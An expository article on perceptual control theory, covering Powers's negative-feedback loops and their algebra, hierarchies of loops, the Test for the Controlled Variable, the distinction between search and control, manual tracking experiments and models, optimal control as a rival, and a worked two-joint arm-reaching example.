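# Perceptual control theory: layered feedback loops as a model of goal pursuit

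## The feedback loop and the hierarchy of loops

Perceptual control theory holds that people and other animals act to keep their perceptions at values they set internally. They do this through a feedback loop in which the organism senses a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts on the difference. For example, a driver holding a steady speed through hills and wind constantly adjusts the pedal, while the speedometer reading barely changes. According to the theory, she controls the reading rather than the pedal, which she moves as much or as little as needed to keep the reading steady.

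William T. Powers (1926–2013), an American medical physicist and control engineer, developed the theory from the 1950s on, mostly as an independent scholar. He published a first version in 1960 with two colleagues from the Veterans Administration Research Hospital in Chicago, the physicist Robert Clark and the clinical psychologist Robert McFarland. He published a full account in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

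Psychologists never widely adopted the theory, and in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993), Powers himself called it a minority position. It is still of interest outside psychology because a feedback loop pursues a goal without generating and choosing among alternative plans, so any behavior that loops can fully explain needs no planner. How much of the behavior of animals, robots and trained neural networks can be explained this way depends on what loops can do, which is more than the example of a thermostat suggests.

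### From cybernetics to psychology

The idea of feedback was decades old by 1960. Engineers had worked out the mathematics of control devices in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1943, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two co-authors linked purpose to feedback, and Wiener later made feedback the core of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* (Cziko, 2000), ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 brought the idea to leading biologists, psychologists and social scientists, but very little came of it. Many participants cared more about information theory, and those who wanted to apply feedback to living things often did not know how a control system works. The digital computer soon drew attention toward symbols and logic.

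The 1960 article, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), openly builds on Wiener. Its annotated reading list refers to one of Wiener's diagrams and equates the arrow marked "input" with the article's "reference level", the target. Powers changed the location of the target. A machine's user sets the target from outside, as a householder does by turning a thermostat's dial. A driver's target can't be set this way, because a speed limit sign reaches her only through her eyes and she may ignore it. Powers therefore put the target inside the organism and treated sensory input as a report only of how things are, not of how they ought to be.

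Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, argues that where a diagram places the target changes what a researcher looks for. Psychologists who studied pilots after the Second World War used the same mathematics, but they treated target and error as stimuli in the environment and measured how a person converts error into movement. When the target is placed inside the person, the researcher tries to discover which perception the person is controlling.

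Powers used the example of a boiler attendant to argue against the psychology that treated behavior as a response to stimuli, in which the nervous system turns events in the surroundings into movements. The attendant has orders to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch by adjusting a burner. The pressure drops because someone in another building has switched on a machine, or because the fuel is poor, but the attendant sees neither cause. The gauge shows the current pressure but not the target. Its reading is as much an effect of the attendant's adjustments as a cause of them, so neither "stimulus" nor "response" describes it. Powers thought the example also counted against theories in which the brain computes commands and sends them to the muscles, because nobody can work out in advance the right burner setting for a disturbance that nobody can see.

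Cziko describes a demonstration from Powers's 1973 book that uses a coin and two rubber bands knotted together. The participant and the experimenter each hook a finger through one end, and the participant has to keep the knot over the coin while the experimenter pulls the other end around. The participant's hand soon mirrors the experimenter's, and an onlooker would think the participant was watching that hand and copying it. But when the experimenter hides the hand behind a book, leaving the knot and the coin in view, the participant keeps the knot in place as easily as before.

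The participant's hand moves the knot as much as the experimenter's does, so a behaviorist who answers that the knot was the stimulus all along is only half right. At every instant, the participant is partly producing that stimulus. The demonstration rules out the obvious stimulus-response account, but not theories that account for the closed loop. Powers conceded that his sketch of the rival schools was somewhat superficial.

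### Once around the loop

The driver in the earlier example wants to travel at 65 miles per hour. The speedometer reading is the controlled variable, the quantity she keeps near a target despite outside influences. Her eyes turn it into a perceptual signal, a quantity inside the nervous system that represents the reading. Her brain compares this signal with a reference value, here 65. The error is the reference value minus the perceptual signal, so it is 5 at 60 miles per hour and −5 at 70.

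The error drives the output, which is the pressure of her foot on the pedal. The loop's gain is the amount of output per unit of error. The pedal changes the speed, but so do hills, headwinds and a trailer. These outside influences are called disturbances, and they would change the perceptual signal if the loop did not act. The pedal and the disturbances together determine the speed, which moves the needle, where this description of the loop began. All of this happens at once, so no step comes first. For the loop to be stable, the output has to shrink the error that produces it, which is what "negative" means in negative feedback. If the sign were reversed, going slightly too fast would make her speed up further.

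The driver's foot has many other effects, such as burning fuel and making the engine louder, that she may not care about. She also doesn't need to know about the wind. Powers (2003) points out in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory* that an operator with one dial and one knob can keep the dial steady by knowing only which way to turn the knob, without knowing what the dial measures, why it drifts or how the knob affects it.

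The algebra is short. Write p for the perceptual signal, r for the reference value, o for the output, d for the disturbance and G for the gain, and choose units in which output and disturbance simply add up:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Each equation contains what the other determines, so one has to solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in p gives (1 + G)p = Gr + d, and therefore

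p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

We can now compare a strong loop with a weak one when r is 20, first under a disturbance of +10 and then under one of −10.

| Gain G | Disturbance d | Perceptual signal p | Error r − p | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 99 | −10 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 9 | −10 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |

With a gain of 99, a 20-unit change in the disturbance moves the perception by only 0.2, while the output triples from 9.9 to 29.7. An observer who recorded only the output would find the behavior erratic. This is the arithmetic behind Powers's slogan that action varies to keep perception steady.

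The error never quite reaches zero in these cases, because the error drives the output. With a gain of 99, an output of 29.7 requires an error of 0.3. Powers and his co-authors wrote in 1960 that, against a steady disturbance, the loop comes to rest with just enough error left to keep up the required effort. As the gain grows, p approaches r and o approaches r − d. The output therefore cancels the disturbance almost exactly, although no part of the loop measures or predicts d.

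The algebra leaves out time. Suppose the loop with a gain of 99 recomputed its output in full at each step, starting from zero output and a disturbance of 10. The perception is 10 and the error is 10, so the output jumps to 990. The perception becomes 1,000, the error −980, and the next output −97,020, and the swings keep growing. If the output instead moves only one hundredth of the way toward its computed value at each step, it reaches 9.9 on the first step and stays there. Any fraction above one fiftieth makes the swings grow again. Marken gives the general rule that the higher the gain, the slower the response has to be. The 1960 article assumed stability because human beings visibly have it, and its authors wrote that they would have given up if they had had to design a stable system of many loops themselves.

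### Loops that set the targets of other loops

Powers proposed that the value of 65 is the output of another loop. A control hierarchy is a stack of loops in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference values of lower ones, and only the lowest loops act on the world directly.

Suppose the driver is following a car and wants a gap of 40 meters. Her distance loop compares the gap she sees with 40 meters and sends the speed loop a reference value. This value is 25 meters per second when the gap is right, plus 0.2 for every meter of excess, so at a gap of 50 meters it is 27. The speed loop compares it with the speedometer reading and sets the throttle. If the car ahead is doing 25, the gap closes, and the reference value sinks back to 25 as it does. The speed loop corrects for hills, which hardly affect the distance loop. If the car ahead slows to 24, the gap settles at 35 meters, because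 it takes a shortfall of 5 meters to lower the reference value by one. This shortfall is the distance loop's version of the leftover error in the speed loop.

The higher loop adjusts the speed loop's target instead of pressing the pedal itself, because two loops that push on the same output work against each other. The speed loop would cancel a push on the pedal from above as it cancels any other disturbance. Powers and his colleagues met this problem in the spinal reflexes, which resist any displacement of a limb yet do not stop people from moving. They wrote that a second-level loop sends down "not a muscular force, but a goal", meaning that the brain moves a limb by changing the value that the reflex maintains.

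The arrangement works only if the higher loop is slower than the lower one. The effect of a new speed setting on the gap is clear only once the car has reached that speed, which may take some seconds. If the distance loop keeps raising the setting during that time because the gap is still too wide, the car arrives much too fast, then slows too much when the loop corrects in the other direction, and the gap swings back and forth. If the distance loop changes the setting slowly enough for the speed loop to keep up, it can operate as if the car reached each new speed immediately.

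Cziko describes a way to feel the difference in speed between levels. A participant holds an arm straight out while the experimenter rests a hand on her hand. She is told to drop her arm as soon as she feels a downward push. When the push comes, she first resists it for a fraction of a second, even though it is in the direction she intends to move. The loop that controls the arm's position counters the push before any higher loop can change the position it maintains. The demonstration is good evidence for a fast process beneath a slow one, but other kinds of theories can also account for such an arrangement.

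Powers thought the hierarchy had many levels, each controlling a more abstract kind of perception built from the perceptions below it. Marken's article in Blom, Powers and colleagues (1993), *Closed Loop*, an issue of a newsletter on the theory, gives the mature list of eleven: intensities, sensations (such as colors), configurations (a face, a posture), transitions, events, relationships, categories, sequences, programs (if-then choices), principles and system concepts (whole bodies of principles). In Marken's example of typing the word "hello", the typist controls a sequence of letters through keypress events, the keypresses through transitions from one finger configuration to the next, the configurations through sensed forces, and the forces through muscle tensions. The levels are in this order because higher perceptions depend on lower ones. For example, there can be patches of color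 without a face, but no face without patches of color or shade.

The number eleven has no such rationale. In the preceding issue of *Closed Loop*, Powers explained that he and Clark had found the levels by examining examples one at a time, and he said of his eleven, "I suspect they are too few." The 1973 book had nine. In a 2015 LessWrong summary of that book, also titled *Behavior*, Vaniver judged that the first five levels should attract little controversy, since parts of the nervous system do the jobs that Powers gave them. The upper four share a single chapter and have very little evidence behind them, although they matter most for human errands and inner conflicts. Powers admitted in 1993 that a working model matching many levels of real behavior was "still only a distant prospect". One can therefore accept the lower half as reasonably good physiology and treat the rest as a conjecture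 that the same design repeats at the higher levels.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

Everything an organism does has many effects, and watching the behavior does not show which of them the organism is controlling. Cziko gives the example of Mr. Smith, who is walking down a street. He may want exercise or a newspaper, or he may be breaking in his shoes. Walking also wears out his shoes, whether or not he intends it. Powers proposed the Test for the Controlled Variable to identify which effects an organism is controlling.

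The experimenter first guesses which variable the system controls and disturbs it, gently enough not to overwhelm any system that may be controlling it. The experimenter then compares the resulting change with the change expected if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as expected, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, something is resisting, and the experimenter checks whether the system's own actions are responsible, because a variable can also hold still when it is physically fixed in place. In the worked example above, the disturbance changes by 20 units and the perception by only 0.2, because the output changes by 19.8 in the opposite direction.

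One could tell Mr. Smith that the corner shop has run out of newspapers and that there is a newspaper vending machine in the other direction. If he turns around, that is consistent with the hypothesis that he is out to get a newspaper. Offering him a lift tests whether he is walking for exercise, but less well, because people refuse lifts from strangers for other reasons.

A game that Powers invented shows how hard it can be to identify the variable a person is controlling. The participant arranges four coins and writes down the feature of the arrangement that she means to preserve. She then responds to each of the experimenter's moves by correcting it or saying "no error". To finish, the experimenter must name three moves that she will correct and three that she will leave alone. If her rule is that at least three of the coins lie on a straight line, an experimenter who has "a square" or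 "evenly spaced" in mind can keep guessing wrong for a long time. Several variables usually change together, and only a disturbance that affects them differently will show which one is controlled. For instance, an observer cannot tell whether the driver is controlling her speedometer reading or her true speed until the speedometer goes wrong.

The Test also has a limit in principle: it can identify what a system controls, but not how. A person who weighs six routes to the shop will resist disturbances to her errand at least as strongly as a feedback loop would, so telling the two apart requires a different criterion.

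### Search and control

Hans Blom, a designer of control systems who debated Powers in *Closed Loop*, illustrated the difficulty with a trip to Mars. The fastest way to get there is to accelerate at full thrust until the exact midpoint, turn the ship around, and brake at full thrust the rest of the way. For most of the trip there is nothing to correct. All the skill lies in finding the moment to turn, and Blom noted that people usually find such moments by trial and error or a flash of insight. Similarly, a high jumper has no fixed value to hold, because she wants to go as high as possible.

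Powers replied that a jumper can make the felt thrust follow a changing reference value up to takeoff, and can learn over many jumps how that value should change. Blom then reasonably asked what reference a jumper follows when she clears a height she has never cleared before. Feedback may well carry out the jump, but some other process has to find the pattern to follow, and Blom suggested trial-and-error learning.

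Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, states the distinction most clearly in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which starts from two examples. One is simulated annealing, a computer method for finding a good solution among very many. The program builds a candidate, gets a score for it, alters it and tries again. At first it often accepts worse candidates to avoid getting stuck. Bad candidates only use up computing time, since the program returns just one result at the end. The other example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and fins. It flies only one path and cannot try a turn and then take it back, so every adjustment matters.

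Search, which Demski calls "selection", means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and choosing among them. Control means steering a quantity toward a reference value, and keeping it there, by acting on the error as it arises. The loop in the equations above is pure control because it produces one output at a time, without predicting what a different output would do.

Some systems combine search and control, while others only control. A chess program is a controller within the game, since it cannot take moves back, but it picks each move by an enormous search. A thermostat does no search, and in Demski's view neither does a plant, though it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. Evolution or the training of a neural network may search through vast numbers of designs beforehand and produce a controller that does no searching itself. A missile may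 use a simple world model, an internal structure that can be used to predict the results of its actions, while computing its course from a formula. A controller can therefore have a model without using it to search, and whether good controllers need models at all is a separate dispute.

The border between search and control is blurry. Demski offers no formal definition and admits to still being somewhat confused about it. A gambler choosing among slot machines of unknown quality tries several options, as in search, but pays for every pull, as in control. The distinction matters in practice because Demski was responding to a paper on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside them. That paper left out controllers, and people still disagree about whether a trained model that steers by feedback alone deserves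 the same concern.

### Five signs of planning

Search happens inside a system, so observers often cannot see it. Behavior is easier to observe, and people commonly infer a plan from five of its features. None of these features proves that a search took place, and the simple feedback loop produces some of them without any search.

The oldest sign of goal pursuit is the use of varied means to reach one end. Marken takes it from William James, who in 1890 compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in the way, while Romeo finds another way to Juliet when a wall separates them. Similarly, someone who cannot open a jar grips harder, then tries a cloth, then holds the lid under hot water. An output that changes from 9.9 to 29.7 as conditions require shows this sign in its most modest form. Switching from grip to hot water changes the kind of action,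 and a single loop has only one kind.

When someone carries a full cup of tea upstairs, their legs, back and wrist adjust to one another to keep the tea in the cup. A hierarchy can explain this coordination: one higher loop sets reference values for many lower loops, and each lower loop deals with its own disturbances. This explanation is simpler than a central schedule that specifies the movement of every joint.

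People also act ahead of events. A woman might leave home with an umbrella under a blue sky because rain is forecast for five. A loop acts on its current error, so it can anticipate an event only if its perceptual signal already contains some information about what is coming, such as how fast the gap to the next car is shrinking.

In a detour, someone moves away from a goal in order to reach it. A shopper who sees a bakery across the river, for example, may have to walk away from it to get to the bridge. A single loop that reduced the distance to the bakery would leave the shopper stuck at the railing. Several loops together can get around some obstacles. In a simulation by Powers and the sociologists Clark McPhail and Charles Tucker, reported by Cziko, each simulated individual had one loop for reaching a place or staying near a companion and others for avoiding people and obstacles. With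 suitable settings, they all reached their destinations across a field of scattered obstacles without a planned route. But those obstacles were small. On the way to a distant bridge, the error, here the distance to the bakery, has to grow for a long time before it shrinks, and nothing in such loops would keep the shopper walking.

The last sign is avoiding steps that cannot be undone. A man about to pull his front door shut feels in his pocket for the keys. Feedback corrects errors after they appear, and by the time this error appeared he would already be locked out. He may check because he has pictured being locked out and wants to prevent it. But if he checks every morning out of habit, the perception he controls could be just the feel of keys in his pocket, and he need not have thought of the door.

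## Keeping a cursor on a moving target

The theory's best quantitative evidence comes from a task that takes about a minute. A person moves a handle or joystick to keep a cursor on a target, while a computer records the positions many times a second. Unlike someone studying a walk to the newspaper shop, the experimenter can choose the disturbance, measure the output exactly and decide how the handle affects the cursor.

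Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, began with a target that stood still. Participants used a handle to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots. The bar's position was the sum of the handle's position and a slowly changing random number, the disturbance. Participants could see the bar but could not see or feel the disturbance itself. Practiced participants still kept the bar within about 2 percent of full scale. Powers used simulations to estimate that most of them had a gain of 30 or more, which means that they canceled at least 30/31 of the disturbance.

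The handle's movements mirrored the invisible disturbance, with a correlation above .99 in magnitude, but their correlation with the visible bar was usually below .1. A psychologist who used correlation to find the cause of the movements would have ruled out the bar, the only thing the participants could see. The low correlation makes sense if the output accumulates error over time, as Powers's data suggested, because the handle's position then depends on the whole history of the bar's small deviations and hardly at all on the deviation at any one moment.

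In another run, participants moved the bar up and down in a slow rhythm of their own choosing. When the disturbance came on, the bar kept moving in the same rhythm on the screen, but the handle's movements became irregular. Participants were using varied means to achieve the same end, though only in the limited way that a single loop allows.

Powers then changed the link between handle and bar so that the handle had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the center. Most participants didn't notice. A graph of their hand movements against the disturbance now showed a curve instead of a straight line. The curve was the inverse of the one Powers had programmed, so its shape came from the equipment and not from a law of human behavior. In a more extreme version, the handle worked backward near the center. Some participants complained that it was broken, but they soon learned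 to skip across the bad zone. Inside the zone the feedback is positive, so the loop itself drives the handle out until it reaches a place where control works again, which can look like a decision to jump over an obstacle. Powers's computer simulation skipped across in the same way.

Finally, Powers showed four bars, each with its own disturbance, and a single handle that moved two of them up and the other two down. Participants could pursue at least 16 goals, one at a time, such as holding any one bar still, keeping two level with each other, or lining up three. A statistical version of the Test for the Controlled Variable identified the bar a participant had chosen to hold still. Powers claimed, as "a friendly challenge", that only a control-system model could explain the six experiments. Like the rubber-band demonstration, the experiments rule out a one-way chain from stimulus to response,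 but not other theories that include feedback, as most current theories of movement do.

### A loop fitted to one person

In many later studies, the target moves and only the joystick moves the cursor. The controlled variable is the gap between cursor and target, and the target's movement acts as the disturbance. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) fitted a single loop to this task in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*. The loop runs in steps (Δt) of a sixtieth of a second and has four adjustable parameters: τ, r, K and D.

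p(t) = C(t − τ) − T(t − τ)

The perceptual signal p is the position of the cursor, C, minus the position of the target, T, both as they were τ seconds ago. The delay is there because seeing and moving take time. (The 2017 article applies the delay to the error instead, which comes to the same thing as long as r is constant.)

e(t) = r − p(t)

The reference value r is the gap the person aims to keep. The instructed gap is zero, but someone who habitually holds the cursor a little low has a slightly negative r.

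o(t) = o(t − Δt) + [K × e(t) − D × o(t − Δt)] × Δt

C(t) = o(t)

The new output is the old output plus a correction proportional to the error, minus a small leak. Engineers call this a leaky integrator. If K is 5 per second, each step adds one twelfth of the error, so the cursor moves gradually toward the target instead of jumping. A strong loop needs this slowness to stay stable. When the target stands still, the output settles where K × e equals D × o, so K/D acts as the gain G from the previous section. With K at 5 and D at 0.05, the gain is 100, and the cursor settles at 100 pixels when the target is at 101.

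Twenty adults completed three blocks of 15 one-minute trials, two blocks on one day and the third at least a week later. In each trial, the target followed a new pseudorandom path, generated by a computer to look random. Each participant worked at the highest speed that kept their tracking error below 3 percent of the target's range. For every trial, a program adjusted the four parameters to bring the simulated cursor as close as possible to the real one.

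The parameters were stable within people and differed between them. Parker and colleagues measured the stability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when repeated measurements keep people in the same order. Alpha was .976 for K, .921 for the delay, .920 for the reference value and .880 for the leak. These figures overstate the reliability of a single trial, because alpha rises with the number of measurements. If alpha covers all 45 trials, as the article's methods suggest, then by the standard formula .88 corresponds to an average correlation of only about .14 between trials, and .976 to about .47. The parameters therefore identify a person much less reliably from one minute of tracking than from many.

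The researchers also simulated each person's later trials, first with that person's own parameters from the first block and then with those of the other 19 people. Later on the first day, the error was 2.05 percent of the target's range with a person's own parameters and 2.11 percent with other people's. After a week, the errors were 1.82 and 1.91 percent. The advantage was statistically significant but tiny. Parker and colleagues think that practiced people converge on nearly the same best way of doing the task, which seems right. The small difference also means that most of the model's accuracy doesn't depend on whose parameters it uses.

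### Acting ahead of the target

The loop in these equations always trails a moving target. Suppose the target climbs at a steady 100 pixels per second and K is again 5. To keep up, the output must grow by 100 pixels per second, which takes a constant error of 20 pixels if we ignore the leak. The cursor therefore stays 20 pixels, or 0.2 seconds, behind the target. Raising K would shorten the lag, but with a delay of 0.15 seconds, any K above about 10 makes the cursor swing back and forth more and more widely.

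When experimenters move a target during a reach, the hand takes at least 100 milliseconds to start correcting. But in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) found that 28 participants trailed a sinusoidal target, which moves up and down in a smooth, regular wave, by only 54 milliseconds on average. They trailed a pseudorandom target by 221 milliseconds. The 54-millisecond lag is too short for people merely reacting to what they see, so the participants must have acted in advance.

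Many researchers conclude that the brain contains a predictive model of the target. Parker and colleagues tested a simpler idea, in which the target's velocity shifts its perceived position forward:

p(t) = C(t − τ) − [T(t − τ) + V × target velocity at t − τ]

(The article prints the velocity term with the opposite sign, which would shift the target backward. The sign here follows the article's description.) In the example above, a V of 0.2 seconds puts the perceived target 20 pixels further up, and the lag disappears. This works well for a slow wave, because adding a small multiple of the wave's slope produces almost the same wave a little earlier. The experiment's sinusoid took about 16 seconds per cycle, so a V of 0.2 seconds shifts it almost exactly 0.2 seconds earlier and makes it only 0.3 percent taller.

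The formula uses the target's position and speed at one moment, not its wave pattern, and would be the same for a target that had never moved that way before. A loop can therefore act ahead of events without a model of the target's pattern, provided that its perceptual signal includes a rate of change.

To find out whether people track this way, Parker and colleagues fitted the loop with and without the velocity term at 60 fixed delays, from almost zero to nearly half a second. They fitted the parameters on half of the trials and tested them on the other half. In their abstract, they report that including velocity improved the fit at delays above 120 milliseconds for sinusoidal targets, but only above 300 milliseconds for pseudorandom ones. In the detailed results, however, the two models' overall errors for sinusoidal targets differed reliably only at delays above 170 milliseconds, although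 their timing already differed at delays of 85 milliseconds and above. For pseudorandom targets, the difference in overall error was not statistically significant at any delay.

The main evidence for including velocity is that the plain loop matched sinusoidal tracking best at a delay of under 2 milliseconds, which is physically impossible for a person. The loop with velocity matched it about equally well at every delay. A simple loop with a realistic delay can therefore produce the anticipation, but this doesn't show that people produce it the same way.

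The velocity account does not easily explain why participants did not seem to use the speed of the pseudorandom targets, which was just as visible and would have helped there too. A loop with a fixed V would anticipate both kinds of target, so something must adjust V, or replace the strategy altogether, depending on how regular the target is. Parker and colleagues suggest that people pick up local cues, since the sinusoid always turned around near the edges of its range while the pseudorandom target could turn anywhere. But every participant also saw the same wave for at least 15 trials and may have learned it. Parker and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not fit a model that learns the pattern.

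In the 1950s, the psychologist E. C. Poulton used "speed anticipation" to mean predicting a target's movement from its current speed, and "course anticipation" to mean predicting it from a known pattern. There is good evidence that people can use course anticipation. In an experiment by Ewolds and colleagues, described in the 2020 article, participants tracked a repeated stretch of a pseudorandom path more accurately than new stretches, even when they had not noticed the repetition. Speed anticipation cannot explain the difference, because the target's speed is equally visible in new and repeated stretches. The participants must have retained something about the path itself. The experimenters did not measure whether the participants' lag also became shorter.

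*An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, a doctoral thesis (Parker, 2018), describes studies in which a regularly moving target disappears for a while. People continue to follow its path, though their timing drifts and their movements shrink. The plain loop has nothing to correct once the target is out of sight, so to continue, a person needs a remembered or extrapolated path, which is a simple kind of world model. Following this path still requires no search, because the person doesn't have to compare it with alternatives.

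### What the fits can show

Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory*, reviewed all the tracking studies they could find in which researchers had simulated a person's data with the theory's model. The 13 studies had 53 participants in total. The reviewers concluded that people control perceptions against disturbances in these tasks, and that the values they aim for are their own. Several of the reviewers had worked on the 2017 study, the largest of the 13.

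According to an earlier version of the review, in Parker's thesis, the only participant in five studies was one of the authors, and at most four studies tested the model on data other than those used to fit it. Correlations between simulated and real cursors ran from .96 to .999, but a practiced person keeps the cursor so close to the target that any model that tracks well will produce similar cursor movements.

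In the 2020 experiment, participants' cursors were typically about 26 pixels from the sinusoidal target, on a scale of 1,000 pixels. Using the target's position to predict the cursor's would therefore have been wrong by about 26 pixels, while the best loop was wrong by about 24. For pseudorandom targets, the errors were 28 and 22 pixels, respectively. The loop explains some of how people deviate from the target, but much less than a correlation of .99 suggests.

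Comparisons between models are more informative. W. T. Bourbon and Powers compared the loop with two models in which the target drives the hand directly, without feedback. One of these failed when the target moved unpredictably, and both failed when a hidden disturbance also pushed the cursor, while the loop worked in every condition. But when the target moved in a regular zigzag and nothing disturbed the cursor, a model without feedback did slightly better than the loop. Parker points out that this loop had no delay, and that a realistic delay would have made it do worse still.

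Marken tested which perception people control by varying the sideways distance between cursor and target, which changes the angle between them but not the difference in height. People tracked worse as the distance grew. A loop that controlled the angle showed the same decline, but a loop that controlled the difference in height did not. This is stronger evidence than another close fit because the test distinguished between the two models.

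### The rival: optimal control

Many researchers outside the theory explain tracking by optimal control, in which a person acts by the rule that keeps some total penalty as low as possible. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applied this to targets that move in small random steps, to estimate how well people see from how they track the target.

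In their account, a person gets only a noisy glimpse y of the target at each step, and combines it with a prediction from an internal model of how the target moves:

estimate = prediction + k × (y − prediction)

This is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something from noisy observations. The noisier the glimpses, the smaller k becomes, and the more the person relies on the prediction. The person then moves the cursor by

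u = L × (estimated target − estimated cursor)

where L is the fraction that minimizes the squared gap plus c times the squared movement, added up over the trial. The constant c stands for effort. If it is 0, the best rule is to close the whole estimated gap at every step, and if it is 2, the best rule is to close exactly half.

The second equation describes a feedback loop with a reference value of zero. Because L is fixed in advance, each movement takes one multiplication and no comparison of possible movements. Optimal control of this kind therefore adds a world model to the loop, but not search. Even the world model adds little when the target steps at random, because the best guess about where the target will be next is where it seems to be now, so the filter only smooths the input. The two accounts are so similar that both will fit ordinary tracking well.

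Perceptual control theory and optimal control differ when the experimenter changes what the person can see. If the target becomes faint, the optimal k falls and tracking becomes slower. A perceptual control loop can imitate this with a lower K, but the theory does not explain why K should fall. Optimal control has the advantage of deriving the change from the noise.

The drawback of this account is its flexibility. Straub and Rothkopf compared four versions of it on mouse-tracking data from three people. The version that did best allowed each person to be wrong about how the target moves. Two of the three tracked as if the target had a velocity of its own, which it did not. In practice, such a belief has much the same effect as V in the loop above. With enough freedom to choose costs and mistaken beliefs, a researcher can describe many ways of tracking as optimal.

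Supporters of internal models argue mainly from feedback delay. In simulations reported in *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update* (2013), a controller had to hold a joint at a set angle using feedback that was 60 milliseconds old. When its estimator ignored the delay, outside pushes tended to make the controller unstable. Making it rely less on feedback restored stability, but its corrections were then slower than human ones. Modelers still build the delay into the estimator, as in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* (2026), a study of two people sharing a cursor.

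Other experimenters have added a delay between hand and cursor. In *The Mechanical Representation of Temporal Delays* (2017), participants who practiced with a mechanical disturbance tracked worse when a delay replaced it, while those who switched from a delay to the disturbance improved. The researchers infer that the brain models the delay as a mechanical load. The result is suggestive, but people who had only retuned K and D during practice might also do worse after a switch.

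The fine detail of movement may be a better test than overall accuracy. People track a target with small separate corrections, two or three per second, and the model in *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (2019) reproduced this rhythm by combining delayed feedback with a Kalman filter. The perceptual control studies in the review scored overall fit and did not separate errors of timing from errors of size. Parker acknowledges that none of them adequately compared the loop with a modern theory that combines feedback and prediction. Straub and Rothkopf did not include a plain perceptual control loop among their four models. So far, good fits support the view that tracking uses feedback, but they do not establish whether it also uses an internal estimate.

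### One loop or several

A single loop that tracks well is no evidence for a hierarchy. In most of the fitted models, the researcher or a computer program sets the loop's reference value as a constant, and nothing in the data shows that a higher loop's output supplies it. Tracking with one handle also leaves most of the five signs of planning untested. Participants need no detour because nothing blocks the direct path to the target, and they can correct every slip a moment later.

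Coordination becomes relevant when a person has more than one thing to control. Parker describes a task in which Marken gave participants two game paddles and asked them to keep three cursors a constant distance apart. Each paddle moved one cursor, and participants could not move the third. In some runs, each paddle also disturbed the other one's cursor. Marken simulated the results with two lower loops that controlled the cursors' positions and two higher loops that set the lower loops' reference values. The simulated cursors correlated .98 with the real ones. In another study, participants used a mouse to move a cursor in two dimensions at once, and its diagonal paths made it look as if they were controlling a single quantity. Two independent loops on the same level reproduced these paths, so coordinated movement doesn't always need a higher loop.

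Marken and Powers found better evidence for something above the tracking loop by reversing the handle's effect mid-trial. The cursor moved away from the target for about half a second before the participant reversed the direction of their movements and regained control. A single loop with a fixed sign would have kept increasing the error, so some slower process must have detected the failure and changed how the loop worked. But this change reversed the loop's sign, whereas a higher loop in the theory's hierarchy only sets a lower loop's reference value.

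Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, looked for the levels more directly. They asked 16 students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in the same animated display, using the same key press. The students responded more slowly when the perception was of a higher order in Powers's list. The hierarchy predicts this ordering, but so does any theory in which a sequence takes longer to recognize than a shape.

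## Reaching with a many-jointed arm

In the tracking tasks, participants had at most one handle for each thing they controlled, so there was only one way to correct an error. With an arm there are many ways, because it can turn in seven independent ways from shoulder to wrist, while a fingertip's position has only three dimensions. For example, someone with a finger on an elevator button can swing her elbow up and down without lifting the finger.

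Calculating the fingertip's position from the joint angles takes only trigonometry. The inverse problem, finding joint angles that put the fingertip in a given place, usually has infinitely many solutions. Choosing the best one, perhaps the one that takes the least effort, seems to require a search over postures. A second inverse problem is to find the muscle forces that will produce the movement, given the arm's weight and momentum. Powers (1999) complained in *A model of kinesthetically and visually controlled arm movement* that in many models the brain does both calculations before the arm moves.

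Vaniver, who summarized Powers's 1973 book, prefers the answer that the nervous system does not solve the hard problem. Calculation uses energy, just as movement does, so a decent posture that takes little calculation to find may be better than the best one. Each joint could move in the direction that brings the finger closer to its target, and keep correcting as the finger approaches.

### A two-joint example

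Suppose an arm with two links of length 1 lies flat on a table, with its shoulder at (0, 0). The shoulder angle is 0 and the elbow is bent by 90 degrees, so the hand is at (1, 1). The target is at (0.5, 1.2), which makes the error (−0.5, 0.2), a distance of 0.54.

To use this error, the loop needs some information about how each joint moves the hand. Turning the shoulder swings the whole arm and moves the hand left and up at equal rates, or (−1, 1) per radian. Turning the elbow moves only the forearm, and the hand goes straight left, or (−1, 0). The Jacobian is the table of these four rates, with one column for each joint:

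J = [ −1  −1 ]
  [  1   0 ]

A joint should turn more if it moves the hand in the direction of the error. To measure this, we multiply each joint's two rates by the two parts of the error and add the results. This gives (−1)(−0.5) + (1)(0.2) = 0.7 for the shoulder and (−1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.2) = 0.5 for the elbow. In matrix notation, this is the transposed Jacobian times the error, and the rule is

change in angles = 0.3 × Jᵀ × error

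The shoulder turns by 0.21 radians and the elbow by 0.15, about 12 and 9 degrees. The hand lands near (0.63, 1.14), which is 0.14 from the target. Two more corrections, each using a Jacobian recalculated for the new posture, reduce the distance to 0.05 and then 0.03. The factor of 0.3 acts as a gain, and setting it too high is harmful, as in the earlier loops. With a factor of 1, the first correction would overshoot and leave the hand 0.69 from the target, farther than it started.

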